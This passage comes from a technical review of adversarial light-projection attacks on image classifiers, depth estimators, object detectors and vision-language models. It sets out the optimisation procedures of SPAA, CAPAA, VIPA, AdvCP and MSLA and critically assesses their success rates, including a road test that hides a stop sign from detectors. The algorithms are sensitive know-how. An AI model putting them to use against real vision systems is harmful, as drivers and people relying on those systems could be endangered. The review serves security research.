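A weighted sum has a practical weakness. One value of $\lambda$ has to suit every stage of the search, although the attacker cares little about faintness until the pattern works, and little about extra strength afterwards. Huang and Ling tried such a sum for their method, SPAA, and got worse results than by pursuing the two aims in turn. Their procedure uses PCNet, the network that they trained to predict the camera's picture:

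1. Start with the plain grey projector image.
2. Predict the camera's picture under the current pattern. Read off $p$, the classifier's probability for the chosen wrong label, and $d$, the $L_2$ difference from the grey-lit scene.
3. If $p$ is below 0.9, or $d$ is below a set minimum, change the pattern in the direction that raises $p$ fastest.
4. Otherwise, change it in the direction that lowers $d$ fastest, with a step half as long.
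5. Cut off any values outside the projector's range and go back to step 2.
6. After 50 rounds, keep the pattern with the smallest $d$ among those that fool the classifier.

Once the classifier is confidently wrong in simulation, the procedure makes the pattern fainter until the confidence drops below 0.9, then strengthens it again and repeats the cycle. For an untargeted attack, the adversarial step lowers the probability of the correct label instead.

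Although the attack is designed to be stealthy, it sets a minimum for the visible change. Like the requirement for high confidence, this minimum is a safety margin against PCNet's errors. In one of Huang and Ling's examples, a real soccer ball under the projection was labeled "table lamp" with a probability of 0.63, well below the search's target of 0.9.

### Scores for visible change

Huang and Ling report several scores, which respond to different kinds of change. Their $L_2$ figures are small enough that they must be averages per pixel, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is another common score and contains much the same information. It converts the mean squared difference (MSE) between the pictures into decibels:

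$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

If every value differs by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 decibels. A higher PSNR means the pictures are more similar. Neither score accounts for human vision, so a change that people barely notice counts as much as an obvious one of the same numerical size.

$\Delta E$ is meant to correct this for colour. These papers use the CIEDE2000 version, which converts both pictures into a colour space where equal distances look roughly equally different, then corrects further for lightness, saturation and hue. By convention, a $\Delta E$ of about 1 is the smallest difference a person can see between two plain patches side by side. *CAPAA* justifies using $\Delta E$ by citing earlier experiments in which $\Delta E$ matched human perception better than $L_p$ distances did.

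SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures. For one window it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2+k_1)(2\sigma_{12}+k_2)}{(\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+k_1)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+k_2)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average brightnesses, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ the variances, $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and 1 means that the pictures are identical. A slight, even brightening hardly lowers SSIM. Fine noise on a smooth surface lowers it a lot, because the noise adds structure that wasn't there before.

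All of these scores are averages over the picture. A pattern that changes 4% of the picture by a $\Delta E$ of 50 has an average of 2, the same as a pattern that changes the whole picture by 2. Anyone would notice the first pattern, but the second might escape attention.

### What SPAA achieved

Huang and Ling tested each setting of SPAA on thirteen scenes and three classifiers, with ten wrong labels as targets, making 390 targeted attempts and 39 untargeted ones. The table compares the results with those of the two-step method and the enlarged single pixel, averaged over the three classifiers. One row comes from the supplement, where Huang and Ling tried $\Delta E$ instead of $L_2$ as the difference to minimise.

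| Method | Chosen label | Any wrong label | $L_2$ | $\Delta E$ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, minimum change 5 | 61% | 95% | 6.4 | 2.70 | 0.937 |
| SPAA, minimum change 7 | 81% | 100% | 7.8 | 3.31 | 0.903 |
| SPAA, minimum change 9 | 87% | 100% | 9.7 | 4.00 | 0.870 |
| SPAA, minimum change 11 | 90% | 100% | 11.5 | 4.65 | 0.841 |
| SPAA with $\Delta E$, minimum change 7 | 74% | 97% | 7.5 | 2.70 | 0.911 |
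| Two-step method | 32% | 95% | 7.6 | 2.76 | 0.946 |
| Enlarged single pixel | 0% | 15% | 8.2 | 2.44 | 0.975 |

Raising the minimum change from 5 to 7 adds 20 percentage points to the targeted success rate. Raising it from 9 to 11 adds less than 3 points but makes the pattern more visible by about as much as the first increase does. These rates are averages, and results differ widely between classifiers. At the lowest setting, SPAA produced the chosen label in 73% of attempts on ResNet-18 but only 42% on Inception v3.

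The fairest comparison is between methods with the same visible change. At a $\Delta E$ of about 2.7, the two-step method reached the chosen label in 32% of attempts, SPAA in 61%, and SPAA with $\Delta E$ in 74%. This is good evidence that SPAA is more effective at a given colour difference, and that the choice of score during the search matters. However, the ranking is reversed on SSIM, where SPAA with $\Delta E$ has the lowest similarity and the two-step method has the highest.

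Huang and Ling write that SPAA is stealthier than both rival methods, but their table supports this only in part. At its lowest setting, SPAA has the smallest $L_2$ difference. However, its SSIM is worse than the two-step method's at every setting, and the enlarged single pixel scores better than SPAA on both $\Delta E$ and SSIM. That pixel is a coloured square, which Huang and Ling describe as a strong pattern and less stealthy than SPAA's. They are probably right, in which case the most conspicuous pattern in the experiment has the best $\Delta E$ and SSIM scores. The square gets good averages because it leaves most of the scene almost unchanged, although it would be the first thing a visitor saw.

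*CAPAA* later redefined a successful attack as one that fools the classifier with a $\Delta E$ below a given limit, and it plots the success rate against that limit. This stops a method from raising its success rate by using brighter patterns, but $\Delta E$ is still an average, so a small bright square can stay below the limit.

### Searching a few colour parameters

SLAP and SPAA both need gradients, and therefore white-box access to the target model or a similar one. Adversarial colour projection (AdvCP) needs only the predicted label and its confidence. Hu describes the projection by a polygon that marks the lit region, a single colour, and an intensity. A four-sided region brings the total to twelve numbers. In the physical tests, the projection covers the whole object to make the attack less suspicious, so only the colour and intensity are left to choose.

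The search method is particle swarm optimisation. It starts with a set of random candidates, called particles, and moves each one repeatedly through the space of possible parameters. If $\theta$ is a particle's current position and $v$ its velocity, each round applies

$$v\leftarrow \omega v+c_1r_1(\theta_{\text{own}}-\theta)+c_2r_2(\theta_{\text{swarm}}-\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+v.$$

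A particle keeps some of its previous motion and moves towards the best position it has found itself ($\theta_{\text{own}}$) and the best that any particle has found ($\theta_{\text{swarm}}$). The constants $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight these influences, and the random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ vary them. The best position is the one at which the classifier's average confidence in the correct label is lowest over random shifts in brightness, position and colour, as in EOT. The search stops when the label changes.

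The search runs on digital images. The computer mixes the colour into each image linearly, without modelling the surface. AdvCP changed ResNet-50's label for 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Indoors, all 74 samples of real objects, such as a broom, a jersey and a street sign, fooled the classifier. Outdoors, 82% of 112 street-sign samples did. It is unclear how many queries the search needs, because the paper gives the average for ResNet-50 as 597 in one place and 107 in another.

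Hu's tests of the separate parameters suggest that the search contributes less than the success rates imply. When the colour was fixed in advance at each of 27 values, the success rate ranged from 77.8% for mid-grey to 98.1% for magenta, so a colour not chosen for its effect on the classifier still works on most pictures. As with the figurines of 2018, the obvious control is a randomly chosen light, but Hu doesn't report one for the physical tests. The results show that a strong tint confuses ResNet-50, but they are much weaker evidence that the tint needs to be computed.

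Intensity mattered more. The success rate rose from 25% at 0.1 on Hu's scale to 74% at 0.4 and 97.5% at 0.8. AdvCP faces the same trade-off as SPAA, but because it uses a single flat colour, it has fewer ways to become more effective without becoming more visible.

### Scoring each pattern on the real object

An attacker can also avoid gradients by testing patterns in the real scene instead of a simulator. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, project and photograph every candidate pattern, as Nichols and Jasper did with their single pixel. The 2025 attack targets a different kind of model, one that estimates how far away each point in a single camera's picture is. These estimates can help a robot or a vehicle avoid obstacles.

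The attack tries to make an object vanish from the model's depth estimates. It minimizes the sum, over the lit region of the object, of the differences between the depths the model estimates under the pattern and the depths of the same scene without the object.

The optimiser is sep-CMA-ES, short for separable covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In each generation it draws about 30 random patterns from a normal distribution, and the researchers' set-up projects, photographs and scores each one. The optimiser then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better patterns and adjusts how widely each number in the pattern varies in the next generation. The full algorithm also tracks how every pair of numbers varies together, but the separable version omits this to keep the calculation manageable. The population sizes in the experiments imply patterns of roughly 3,000 to 16,000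 numbers, compared with five for the single pixel.

Kusakabe and colleagues built an indoor scene at one-twelfth scale and attacked three objects in it. Most of the tests used an older depth network trained on indoor pictures, and one used the small version of the newer Depth Anything v2.

| Object | Depth model | Effect on the estimated depths |
|---|---|---|
| Locker | Older indoor network | Blurred upper boundary, with part of the locker gone |
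| Gas stove | Older indoor network | Left half gone |
| Sofa | Older indoor network | Almost everything gone except an armrest that the projector did not light |
| Locker | Depth Anything v2 (small) | Locker at the depth of the wall, except at its edges |

They measure the effect by a "presence rate" instead of an error in metres. At each point of the object, they divide the remaining distance between the estimated depth and the background by the original distance between the object and the background, then average the results. A value of 1 means the object is fully present, and 0 means it has disappeared. For the locker and Depth Anything v2, the rate was 0.312, so on average the estimates kept about 31% of the locker's original separation from the background. The paper states no other presence rate in its text, and this one can't be converted into metres without the original depths.

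One comparison supports optimising the pattern on real captures. A pattern optimised in a computer simulation made the right half of the locker vanish in that simulation, but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the real model. The pattern optimised on real captures had an effect in the real scene comparable to that of the simulated pattern in simulation. Kusakabe and colleagues attribute the simulated pattern's weaker effect on the real model to differences between the simulated and real conditions. A better simulator, such as one fitted to photographs of the actual scene, might have reduced those differences.

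Computing a pattern from real captures is slow. The first locker experiment ran for 900 generations of 28 patterns, or 25,200 projections and photographs, and the attack on Depth Anything v2 needed 54,400. At one capture per second, a single pattern would take 7 hours in the first case and 15 in the second. Huang and Ling photographed each scene 500 times to train PCNet and then computed all 33 patterns for that scene in 34 seconds. An attacker who relies on real captures needs hours of undisturbed access to a motionless scene and to the model's output, but no knowledge of the model's internals.

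The miniature scene also made the attack easier. A full-size locker has 144 times the surface area of a one-twelfth-scale model, so lighting it equally brightly takes 144 times as much light.

Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns are substantial and perceptible. Their objective contains no term for the size of the change, and their search starts from full white light, so the method does not favour faint patterns.

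### Whether anyone would notice

Gnanasambandam and colleagues deny that OPAD can go unnoticed, while Huang and Ling put the word "stealthy" in the name of their method, SPAA. The measured changes don't explain this disagreement. In four successful OPAD attacks, the normal and attacked pictures differed by an average of 3.2 to 5.8 on a scale of 0 to 255. SPAA's averages were 6.4 to 11.5. The two papers may compute their averages differently, and they used different scenes, but the OPAD patterns that Gnanasambandam and colleagues call "still visible" are at least not obviously stronger than SPAA's.

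The optical losses that Gnanasambandam and colleagues cite force the attacker to send a stronger pattern, but an observer sees only the light reflected from the surface, so a stronger input does not necessarily make the change more visible. The optics affect the visible change by ruling out some colours, which may force the attacker to change the remaining ones more to produce a wrong label. Each object therefore has a smallest change that works, though a person would not necessarily notice it.

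The evidence for stealthiness also has gaps. SPAA's average $\Delta E$ of 2.7 to 4.7 is above 1, the conventional threshold for noticing a difference between colour patches side by side, although a passer-by has no clean copy of the object for comparison. The scores also don't include the change from an unlit scene to a grey-lit one, which someone who knew the object might notice before any pattern. Huang and Ling set their camera to 320 by 240 pixels, so the scores can miss fine texture visible to someone standing near the object.

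*VIPA* rates the stealthiness of six projector methods as "low" for the single pixel, "medium" for OPAD and AdvCP, and "high" for SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA itself. These ratings are the authors' judgement, and Bingyao Huang is an author of all three top-rated papers. Hu is more favourable to AdvCP and claims that people have difficulty telling its coloured light from natural light on a street sign, because city dwellers are used to such light. Hu supports this only with example pictures.

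None of this replaces testing with people. Huang and Ling, Hu, and Kusakabe and colleagues report no tests with human observers, and the description of OPAD's patterns as "still visible" is also the researchers' own judgment. Liu and colleagues did run a user study for their attack on face recognition. For objects and signs, a useful test would be to show people the real scene once, without telling them about the projection, and ask whether anything looked odd. The scene would have to include the projector, because a faint pattern is of little use to an attacker if people nearby can see the beam.

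## One pattern for many viewpoints and many models

SPAA, which uses a learned simulator of the projector and camera, computes each pattern for one camera position and one classifier. But the camera may be on a moving vehicle, several cameras may watch the same object, or the system may run a network the attacker has never seen.

### Why a fitted pattern fails elsewhere

When the camera moves, it may no longer capture part of the pattern. In one scene in *CAPAA*, some of SPAA's light fell on the background behind a teddy bear. After the camera moved by 30°, the bear blocked its view of that light, and every SPAA attempt from that position failed. In another scene, the light on the background ended up outside the frame.

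Changing the network causes a different problem. The attacker adjusts the light to lower the correct label's score in one network, and another network may hardly respond to the same adjustment. SPAA probably makes this worse by trying to keep the light faint, because it removes any light that isn't needed to fool the chosen network at the chosen viewpoint.

An invented example with two linear classifiers shows the trade-off in attacking both at once. Suppose only two values in the picture matter, and the classifiers weight them by $w_1=(3,1)$ and $w_2=(-1,3)$. The best change of length 1 against the first classifier lowers its score by 3.2 and leaves the second classifier's score unchanged. The best change of the same length against the sum of the scores lowers each by 2.2, so it affects both classifiers but has less effect on the first.

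### CAPAA: one pattern for several classifiers

CAPAA applies this idea to neural networks. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\omega_k\,z_y^{(k)}(\hat I),$$

where $\hat I$ is the simulated camera picture, $z_y^{(k)}$ is the raw score that classifier $k$ gives the correct label $y$, and $\omega_k$ is that classifier's weight. As with SLAP's average over distances, a low sum doesn't guarantee success in every case.

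Targeted attacks need a wider safety margin. *CAPAA* gives the example of an attack meant to make a classifier label a teddy bear as a rooster. The attack succeeds in simulation, but under the real projection the classifier outputs "hen". CAPAA therefore divides the raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. If "rooster" leads "hen" by 2 points and the other labels are negligible, its probability is 0.88 at $T=1$ but only 0.73 at $T=2$. The higher temperature leaves more probability to gain, which pushes the search to widen the lead further.

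CAPAA also concentrates the light on the regions that contribute most to the classifiers' labels. For each classifier, it computes a heat map of these regions, called a class activation map, from a photograph of the scene under grey light. It combines the maps and multiplies every update of the pattern by the result, so the background hardly changes. The reasoning is that light on the object is more likely to stay in view when the camera moves.

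The main test used ten scenes and three classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3). Each scene had seven camera settings: the original position, four positions 15° or 30° to either side, and two changes of zoom. The untargeted results in the table are averages over four values of the minimum visible change.

| Method | Classifiers in the loss | Attention map | Any wrong label | $\Delta E$ | SSIM |
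|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | One | No | 64.7% | 3.43 | 0.85 |
| CAPAA, one classifier at a time | One | Yes | 61.8% | 3.07 | 0.89 |
| CAPAA without attention | Three | No | 82.0% | 3.47 | 0.85 |
| CAPAA | Three | Yes | 82.0% | 3.05 | 0.89 |

The summed loss accounts for the whole gain in success rate. The attention map, which was meant to help when the camera moves, left the average success rate unchanged but made the pattern fainter, with a $\Delta E$ about 0.4 lower for the same success.

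The gain of 17 percentage points over SPAA probably doesn't show that one shared pattern beats a specialised pattern on the classifier it was computed for. *CAPAA* describes SPAA's patterns as attacking each classifier individually, and calls this an advantage for SPAA. With ten scenes, seven camera settings and three classifiers, that would give 210 trials at each strength, but one of SPAA's four success rates, 68.73%, isn't a whole number of 210ths. It is 433 of 630, which is what one would expect if each of SPAA's three patterns was tested on all three classifiers. A smaller test in the supplement, with four classifiers and four strengths, also suggests this. If each classifier had been tested with only one pattern at each strength, it would have had four trials from the original camera position, but one of SPAA's success rates there is 44%, which is possible with 16 trials (7 successes)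 but not with four. If this reading is right, two thirds of SPAA's trials in the main test were on classifiers for which the pattern hadn't been computed, and the result shows only that one shared pattern beats specialised ones across a mixed group of classifiers.

The supplement's test used one object, a teddy bear, and added a vision transformer (ViT) to the three classifiers in the loss. CAPAA's pattern fooled the ViT at three of the four strengths from the original camera position, but its success rate on the ViT over all positions was only 15%. The percentages suggest five positions and therefore 20 trials. If so, those three successes were the only ones, and the pattern never fooled the ViT from any other position. *CAPAA* acknowledges that the method depends on camera position, because it computes the loss from only one position.

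### VIPA: one pattern for many camera positions

VIPA fills that gap. It uses the Gaussian-splatting simulator, which also works for new camera positions, and averages the loss over a set $V$ of positions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\omega_k\,z_y^{(k)}(\hat I_v).$$

In the experiments, $V$ contained 18 positions and the sum included three classifiers, so each update of the pattern used 54 predictions. The method resembles expectation over transformation, but the simulated views come from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene instead of random distortions of a flat picture.

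As in SPAA, the search alternates between strengthening the pattern and making it fainter, but the test for when to switch is stricter. In a targeted attack, the search can make the pattern fainter only if every classifier gives the chosen label a high probability from every position; otherwise, it keeps strengthening the pattern. This partly corrects for the weakness of averages, although the updates still follow the average. Training the simulator took about 15 minutes for each scene, and computing a pattern took another 30 to 45.

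*VIPA* reports tests on five scenes (a wardrobe, an envelope, a can of hair spray, a jersey and a water jug) with Inception v3, a ViT and ConvNeXt v2. For each scene, the researchers photographed the real projection from 20 random positions not used in training. They used three settings for the minimum visible change, for a total of 900 untargeted and 900 targeted trials per method.

| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label | $\Delta E$ (untargeted) |
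|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% | 1.64 |
| VIPA, one classifier at a time | 67.1% | 21.8% | 1.53 |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% | 1.58 |

VIPA had the highest success rates without using stronger patterns on average. On the water jug, however, its untargeted pattern had a higher average $\Delta E$ than SPAA's or CAPAA's. These two older methods compute their patterns from one camera position and were not designed for unseen views, so the comparison shows how much less effective they become when the camera moves. It does not show that VIPA is better from a fixed camera.

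The shared pattern also beat VIPA's own specialised patterns, and this time the percentages are consistent with testing each specialised pattern only on its own classifier. In the invented example, by contrast, the shared pattern was somewhat weaker against each classifier than the pattern specialised for it. A possible explanation for VIPA's result is that a pattern computed for one network relies on details of the simulation that the real projection doesn't reproduce, while a pattern that has to work on three networks relies on them less. *VIPA* does not test this.

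The untargeted rates may also include ordinary mistakes. *VIPA* defines the correct label as the one a classifier gives most often across the grey-lit views, because the same clock can be a "wall clock" from one angle and an "analog clock" from another. If a classifier would have given a different label from some test position even under grey light, the trial still counts as a success. There is no error rate under plain grey light to subtract from the success rates. All methods were tested from the same positions, so their ranking should still hold, but 74.9% probably overestimates the effect of the pattern itself.

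This problem affects the targeted rates less, because a classifier is unlikely to output one chosen label by accident. But these rates depend heavily on which label is chosen, and each scene had only one target label.

| Object | Chosen label | SPAA | CAPAA | VIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey | Sweatshirt | 5.0% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| Hair spray | Cocktail shaker | 12.8% | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| Envelope | File | 7.8% | 17.2% | 28.3% |
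| Wardrobe | Barrel | 4.4% | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Water jug | Coffeepot | 6.1% | 5.6% | 17.8% |

Most of these labels resemble the object. VIPA and the older methods all failed to get a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen", which *VIPA* attributes to the large visual difference between the two classes. An attacker who needs an arbitrary wrong label from many angles should expect a success rate below 32%.

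### How many views the attack needs

A separate experiment varied the number of camera positions in the loss and kept everything else the same. It used three new scenes, because the researchers had already dismantled the original five.

| Positions in the loss | Any wrong label | Chosen label | $\Delta E$ (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% | 1.56 |
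| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% | 1.59 |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% | 1.62 |

This is the clearest evidence that a pattern must be computed for many positions if it is to work from many positions. With one position in the loss, VIPA did roughly as well as SPAA and CAPAA had on the other scenes, even though it used the newer simulator. The patterns became slightly more visible with more positions, but an increase of 0.17 in $\Delta E$ is unlikely to explain a 40-percentage-point gain in success. Success was still rising at 18 positions, so the experiment doesn't show where the benefit ends.

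The same method with the same 18 positions succeeded in 74.9% of untargeted trials on the first five scenes and in 90.9% on the three new ones. The choice of scene therefore affects the success rate about as much as the choice between VIPA and SPAA, and eight scenes are too few to estimate the rate for a typical object.

All of these tests used stationary objects at close range. *VIPA* lists camera positions only for the envelope, where the camera was 0.63 to 0.75 metres away, up to 57° to the side and within 18° of horizontal. The envelope's apparent size varied by less than a fifth, while a road sign grows several times larger as a car approaches it. The researchers also took still photographs one position at a time. Their results cover a camera that could be anywhere in front of the object, but not motion blur, changing exposure or decisions based on many successive frames.

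### Models the attacker does not have

"Classifier-agnostic" is a misleading name for methods like these. VIPA apparently used the same three classifiers to compute the patterns and to test them, so its success rates don't show how well the patterns work on other classifiers. *CAPAA* also tests its patterns on four networks that were not used to compute them.

| Unseen classifier | SPAA | CAPAA |
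|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| Swin Transformer-Base | 26.7% | 29.3% |

Computing a pattern on three classifiers instead of one raised its success rate on unseen classifiers by only 2 to 4 percentage points. All three were convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, and a more varied group might have helped more. Here too, there is no error rate for plain grey light, so some of these successes may be images that the classifier would have mislabelled without the pattern.

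Lovisotto and colleagues measured transfer between models of different kinds. They filmed a stop sign under projected patterns computed for one model, then ran the other models on the videos. YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN are object detectors, while Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN are classifiers for cropped traffic signs. They also sent frames to Google's Vision API, a commercial service whose model they couldn't inspect. The table gives the share of frames in which the tested model missed or mislabelled the sign.

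| Pattern for | Tested on | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | 73.4% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Mask-RCNN | YOLOv3 | 98.7% | 32.0% | 0.1% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN | 51.4% | 44.0% | 4.9% |
| Lisa-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | 6.8% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| YOLOv3 | Google Vision | 100.0% | 72.3% | 23.7% |
| Mask-RCNN | Google Vision | 100.0% | 65.9% | 16.7% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | Google Vision | 72.4% | 47.6% | 21.1% |
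| Lisa-CNN | Google Vision | 77.1% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

In dim light, a pattern made for either detector hid the sign from the other detector in most frames and from Google's service in all of them. Transfer between the detectors had almost disappeared at 600 lux, but much of that drop occurred because the patterns had also lost most of their effect on the detectors they were made for. At 300 lux, however, the pattern made for YOLOv3 still hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 96.5% of frames, but from Mask-RCNN in only 3.6%. Black-box attacks therefore seem to need considerably darker surroundings than white-box attacks.

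Patterns computed for object detectors worked poorly on sign classifiers. At 120 lux, neither detector's pattern fooled Gtsrb-CNN in any frame, and the two patterns fooled Lisa-CNN in 15% to 22% of frames. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that computing patterns on more complex models favours the attacker, because Mask-RCNN's patterns transferred to YOLOv3 better than the reverse. But results from two pairs of models aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the possibility that YOLOv3 is simply easier to fool, and the same paper found Mask-RCNN more resilient throughout.

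The results for Google's service are striking, particularly because the threshold favoured the defender, with a frame counting as a detection if the service returned "stop sign" with a confidence above 0.01. But the sample was small, as the researchers sent only one frame in thirty, fewer than 190 for each pattern. They also left out all frames from more than 6 metres away because the service missed most unaltered signs at that distance. Part of the 16% to 24% at 600 lux may be signs at shorter distances that the service would have missed anyway.

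There is another reason to distrust the low success rates in the brightest setting. At 600 lux, the pattern optimised for YOLOv3 fooled Gtsrb-CNN in 32.5% of frames, while the pattern optimised for Gtsrb-CNN itself fooled it in only 7.2%, so something other than the optimisation is causing many of the errors. The comparison also includes no random or plain projection, so even the high rates at 120 lux may be partly due to strong coloured light rather than the specific pattern.

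Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained the two sign classifiers with adversarial examples in their training data. No pattern computed for another model fooled either retrained classifier in any frame, at any of the three light levels. Patterns computed for the ordinary Gtsrb-CNN, however, still fooled its retrained version in 16% of frames at 120 lux and 43% at 300 lux.

### Newer detectors and vision-language models

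These models are old by 2026 standards. The newest image classifier in the tests above, ConvNeXt v2, dates from 2023. The papers found from 2025 and 2026 include no test of a computed projector pattern on a real object against a current object detector or vision-language model, though three studies come close.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector to test edited pictures of vehicles. The detector missed the vehicle in every physical sample, but there were few samples. The attacker also didn't have to work with the colours of a real car, because the projector displayed whole edited images, in some tests on 3D-printed models of the scene.

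*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) varies several simulated light sources at once to mislead vision-language models. It is mainly evidence that these models are sensitive to lighting. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* describes this line of work as generally limited to digital images.

The latter paper's own attack, MSLA, uses a flashlight instead of a projector. The light shines through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out to put a coloured triangle on the scene. A genetic algorithm chooses the nine numbers that describe the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. The main targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that labels a picture by finding the text that matches it best. On 300 digital pictures, simulated triangles reduced the four models' accuracy from 93–98% to 11–36%. The same kind of attack reduced the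 accuracy of LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, from 64% to 26%.

These figures don't apply to projectors. MSLA searches for a separate triangle for each picture, using up to 10,000 model evaluations, rather than for one pattern that works across many views. The simulation also blends the triangle into the picture at half opacity, so it can darken a bright object, which added light can't do. In the physical tests, the researchers filmed clips of 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod and found errors in every task they tested. But OpenAI's version of CLIP, which had lost the most accuracy in the simulation, was one of the harder models to fool with the real flashlight.

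## Road signs and vehicles, and the effect of ambient light

Road signs suit a projector well because they are flat, evenly painted and easy to see from a distance. Worzyk and colleagues published their projected perturbations in 2019. *Adversarials−1*, Worzyk's 2020 doctoral thesis, presents what is probably the same idea as a new way to attack road signs "without physical manipulation". That phrase could describe projecting onto either a displayed picture of a sign or a metal sign, so the work is best treated as an early proposal rather than as evidence about signs on a road. Most of that evidence comes from the stop-sign study by Lovisotto and colleagues.

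### A stop sign in a lecture theatre

Lovisotto and colleagues put a real stop sign, 60 cm wide, in a large lecture theatre. At full white, their projector added about 800 lux to the light on the sign. They tested five levels of ambient light. The room's normal lighting gave 180 lux, and slightly dimmed lighting gave 120 lux. For 300, 440 and 600 lux, they pointed a floodlight at the sign, moving the light closer for each higher level.

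For each light level, the researchers computed one pattern per network, projected it, and filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30° to either side. The attack succeeded in a frame if the network did not report a stop sign. For the two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, this meant that no box labelled "stop sign" scored above a threshold. To crop the frames for the two sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, they marked the sign's position by hand and tracked it through the video with software.

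| Ambient light | Projector light relative to ambient light | Lisa-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100.00% | 99.96% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| 180 lux | 4.4 | 99.95% | 90.53% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 99.81% | 56.51% | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 440 lux | 1.8 | 98.44% | 56.34% | 49.5% | 3.3% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 69.05% | 12.79% | 17.8% | 0.4% |

The classifiers' rates come from the paper's defence tests, with no defence applied, and the detectors' rates come from its transfer tests. The transfer tests count different frames and mostly give lower rates for the classifiers, which is why the previous section gave 7.2% for Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux.

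Brighter ambient light weakened the attack on all four networks, but the amount of light needed varied widely between them, even with the same sign and projector. Mask R-CNN found the sign in most frames at 300 lux, while Lisa-CNN still missed it in more than two thirds of frames at 600 lux.

The rates are less precise than their decimals suggest. Each rate covers thousands of frames, but the frames all show the same sign under the same pattern, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. A second pattern computed for the same network and light level might have given a noticeably different rate.

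Without a projection, all four networks recognised the sign reliably at 180 lux, apart from a few misses by Lisa-CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues report no such check for the brighter indoor settings, but the results for Gtsrb-CNN suggest that one was needed. The attack's success rate against this network hardly changed between 300 and 440 lux, although the projection became about a third weaker relative to the room light. At 440 lux, as at 600, patterns computed for other networks also worked suspiciously well on it. In the transfer tests at 440 lux, the two detectors' patterns fooled it in 40% to 41% of frames, compared with 44% for its own pattern. The floodlight alone may have caused some of the errors.

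Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN may also have been unusually easy targets. Lovisotto and colleagues had downloaded both from the code released with the sticker attacks by Eykholt and colleagues, and they concluded from a separate test that the networks' original training had included too few variations of each picture. They then retrained each network from scratch by ordinary means and ran the new versions on the same videos. No pattern fooled either new version in a measurable share of frames at any of the five light levels, not even the one that had fooled the downloaded Gtsrb-CNN 99.9% of the time. Patterns computed specifically for the new versions may well fool them, but the result suggests that an attacker needs the exact network, not just one of the same design, at least for these small classifiers.

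### Why Mask R-CNN resisted better

Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection of the sign in a window. They offer two possible reasons for the model's resistance. It is a larger network and may have learned more robust features. It also works in two stages, first proposing regions that might contain an object and then labelling each one, whereas YOLOv3 does both in a single pass.

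The outline probably matters because the patterns were projected onto the face of the sign, where light can replace red and white with other colours but can't move the edge between the sign and its background. A network that relies on shape therefore loses less information than one that relies on colour. This would also fit the finding that Mask R-CNN resisted best at short distances, where the outline is sharpest. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for instance by also lighting the background so that the edge disappears.

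Mask R-CNN was more resistant than YOLOv3 even though its detection threshold should have made it easier to defeat. A box had to score above 0.6 to count as a detection for Mask R-CNN, but only above 0.4 for YOLOv3. Mask R-CNN was also slower, taking 300 milliseconds per frame compared with 22 for YOLOv3.

### Driving towards the sign at dusk

For the road test, Lovisotto and colleagues mounted the sign two metres above the ground beside a private road, with the projector about two metres in front of it. They drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on, shortly before sunset in early October, and filmed the approach with a phone inside the car. About 120 lux of ambient light fell on the sign. They reused the patterns from the lecture theatre at 120 lux.

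Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, both classifiers failed in every frame, and the two detectors missed the sign in over 77% of frames. Closer than 7 metres, the sign was outside the picture because the camera's angle was fixed. The patterns therefore still worked in a new place, with a moving camera, and at distances beyond the indoor test's maximum of 12 metres. Arguably the study's most important practical finding is that an attacker can prepare a pattern elsewhere and so does not need long preparation beside the target.

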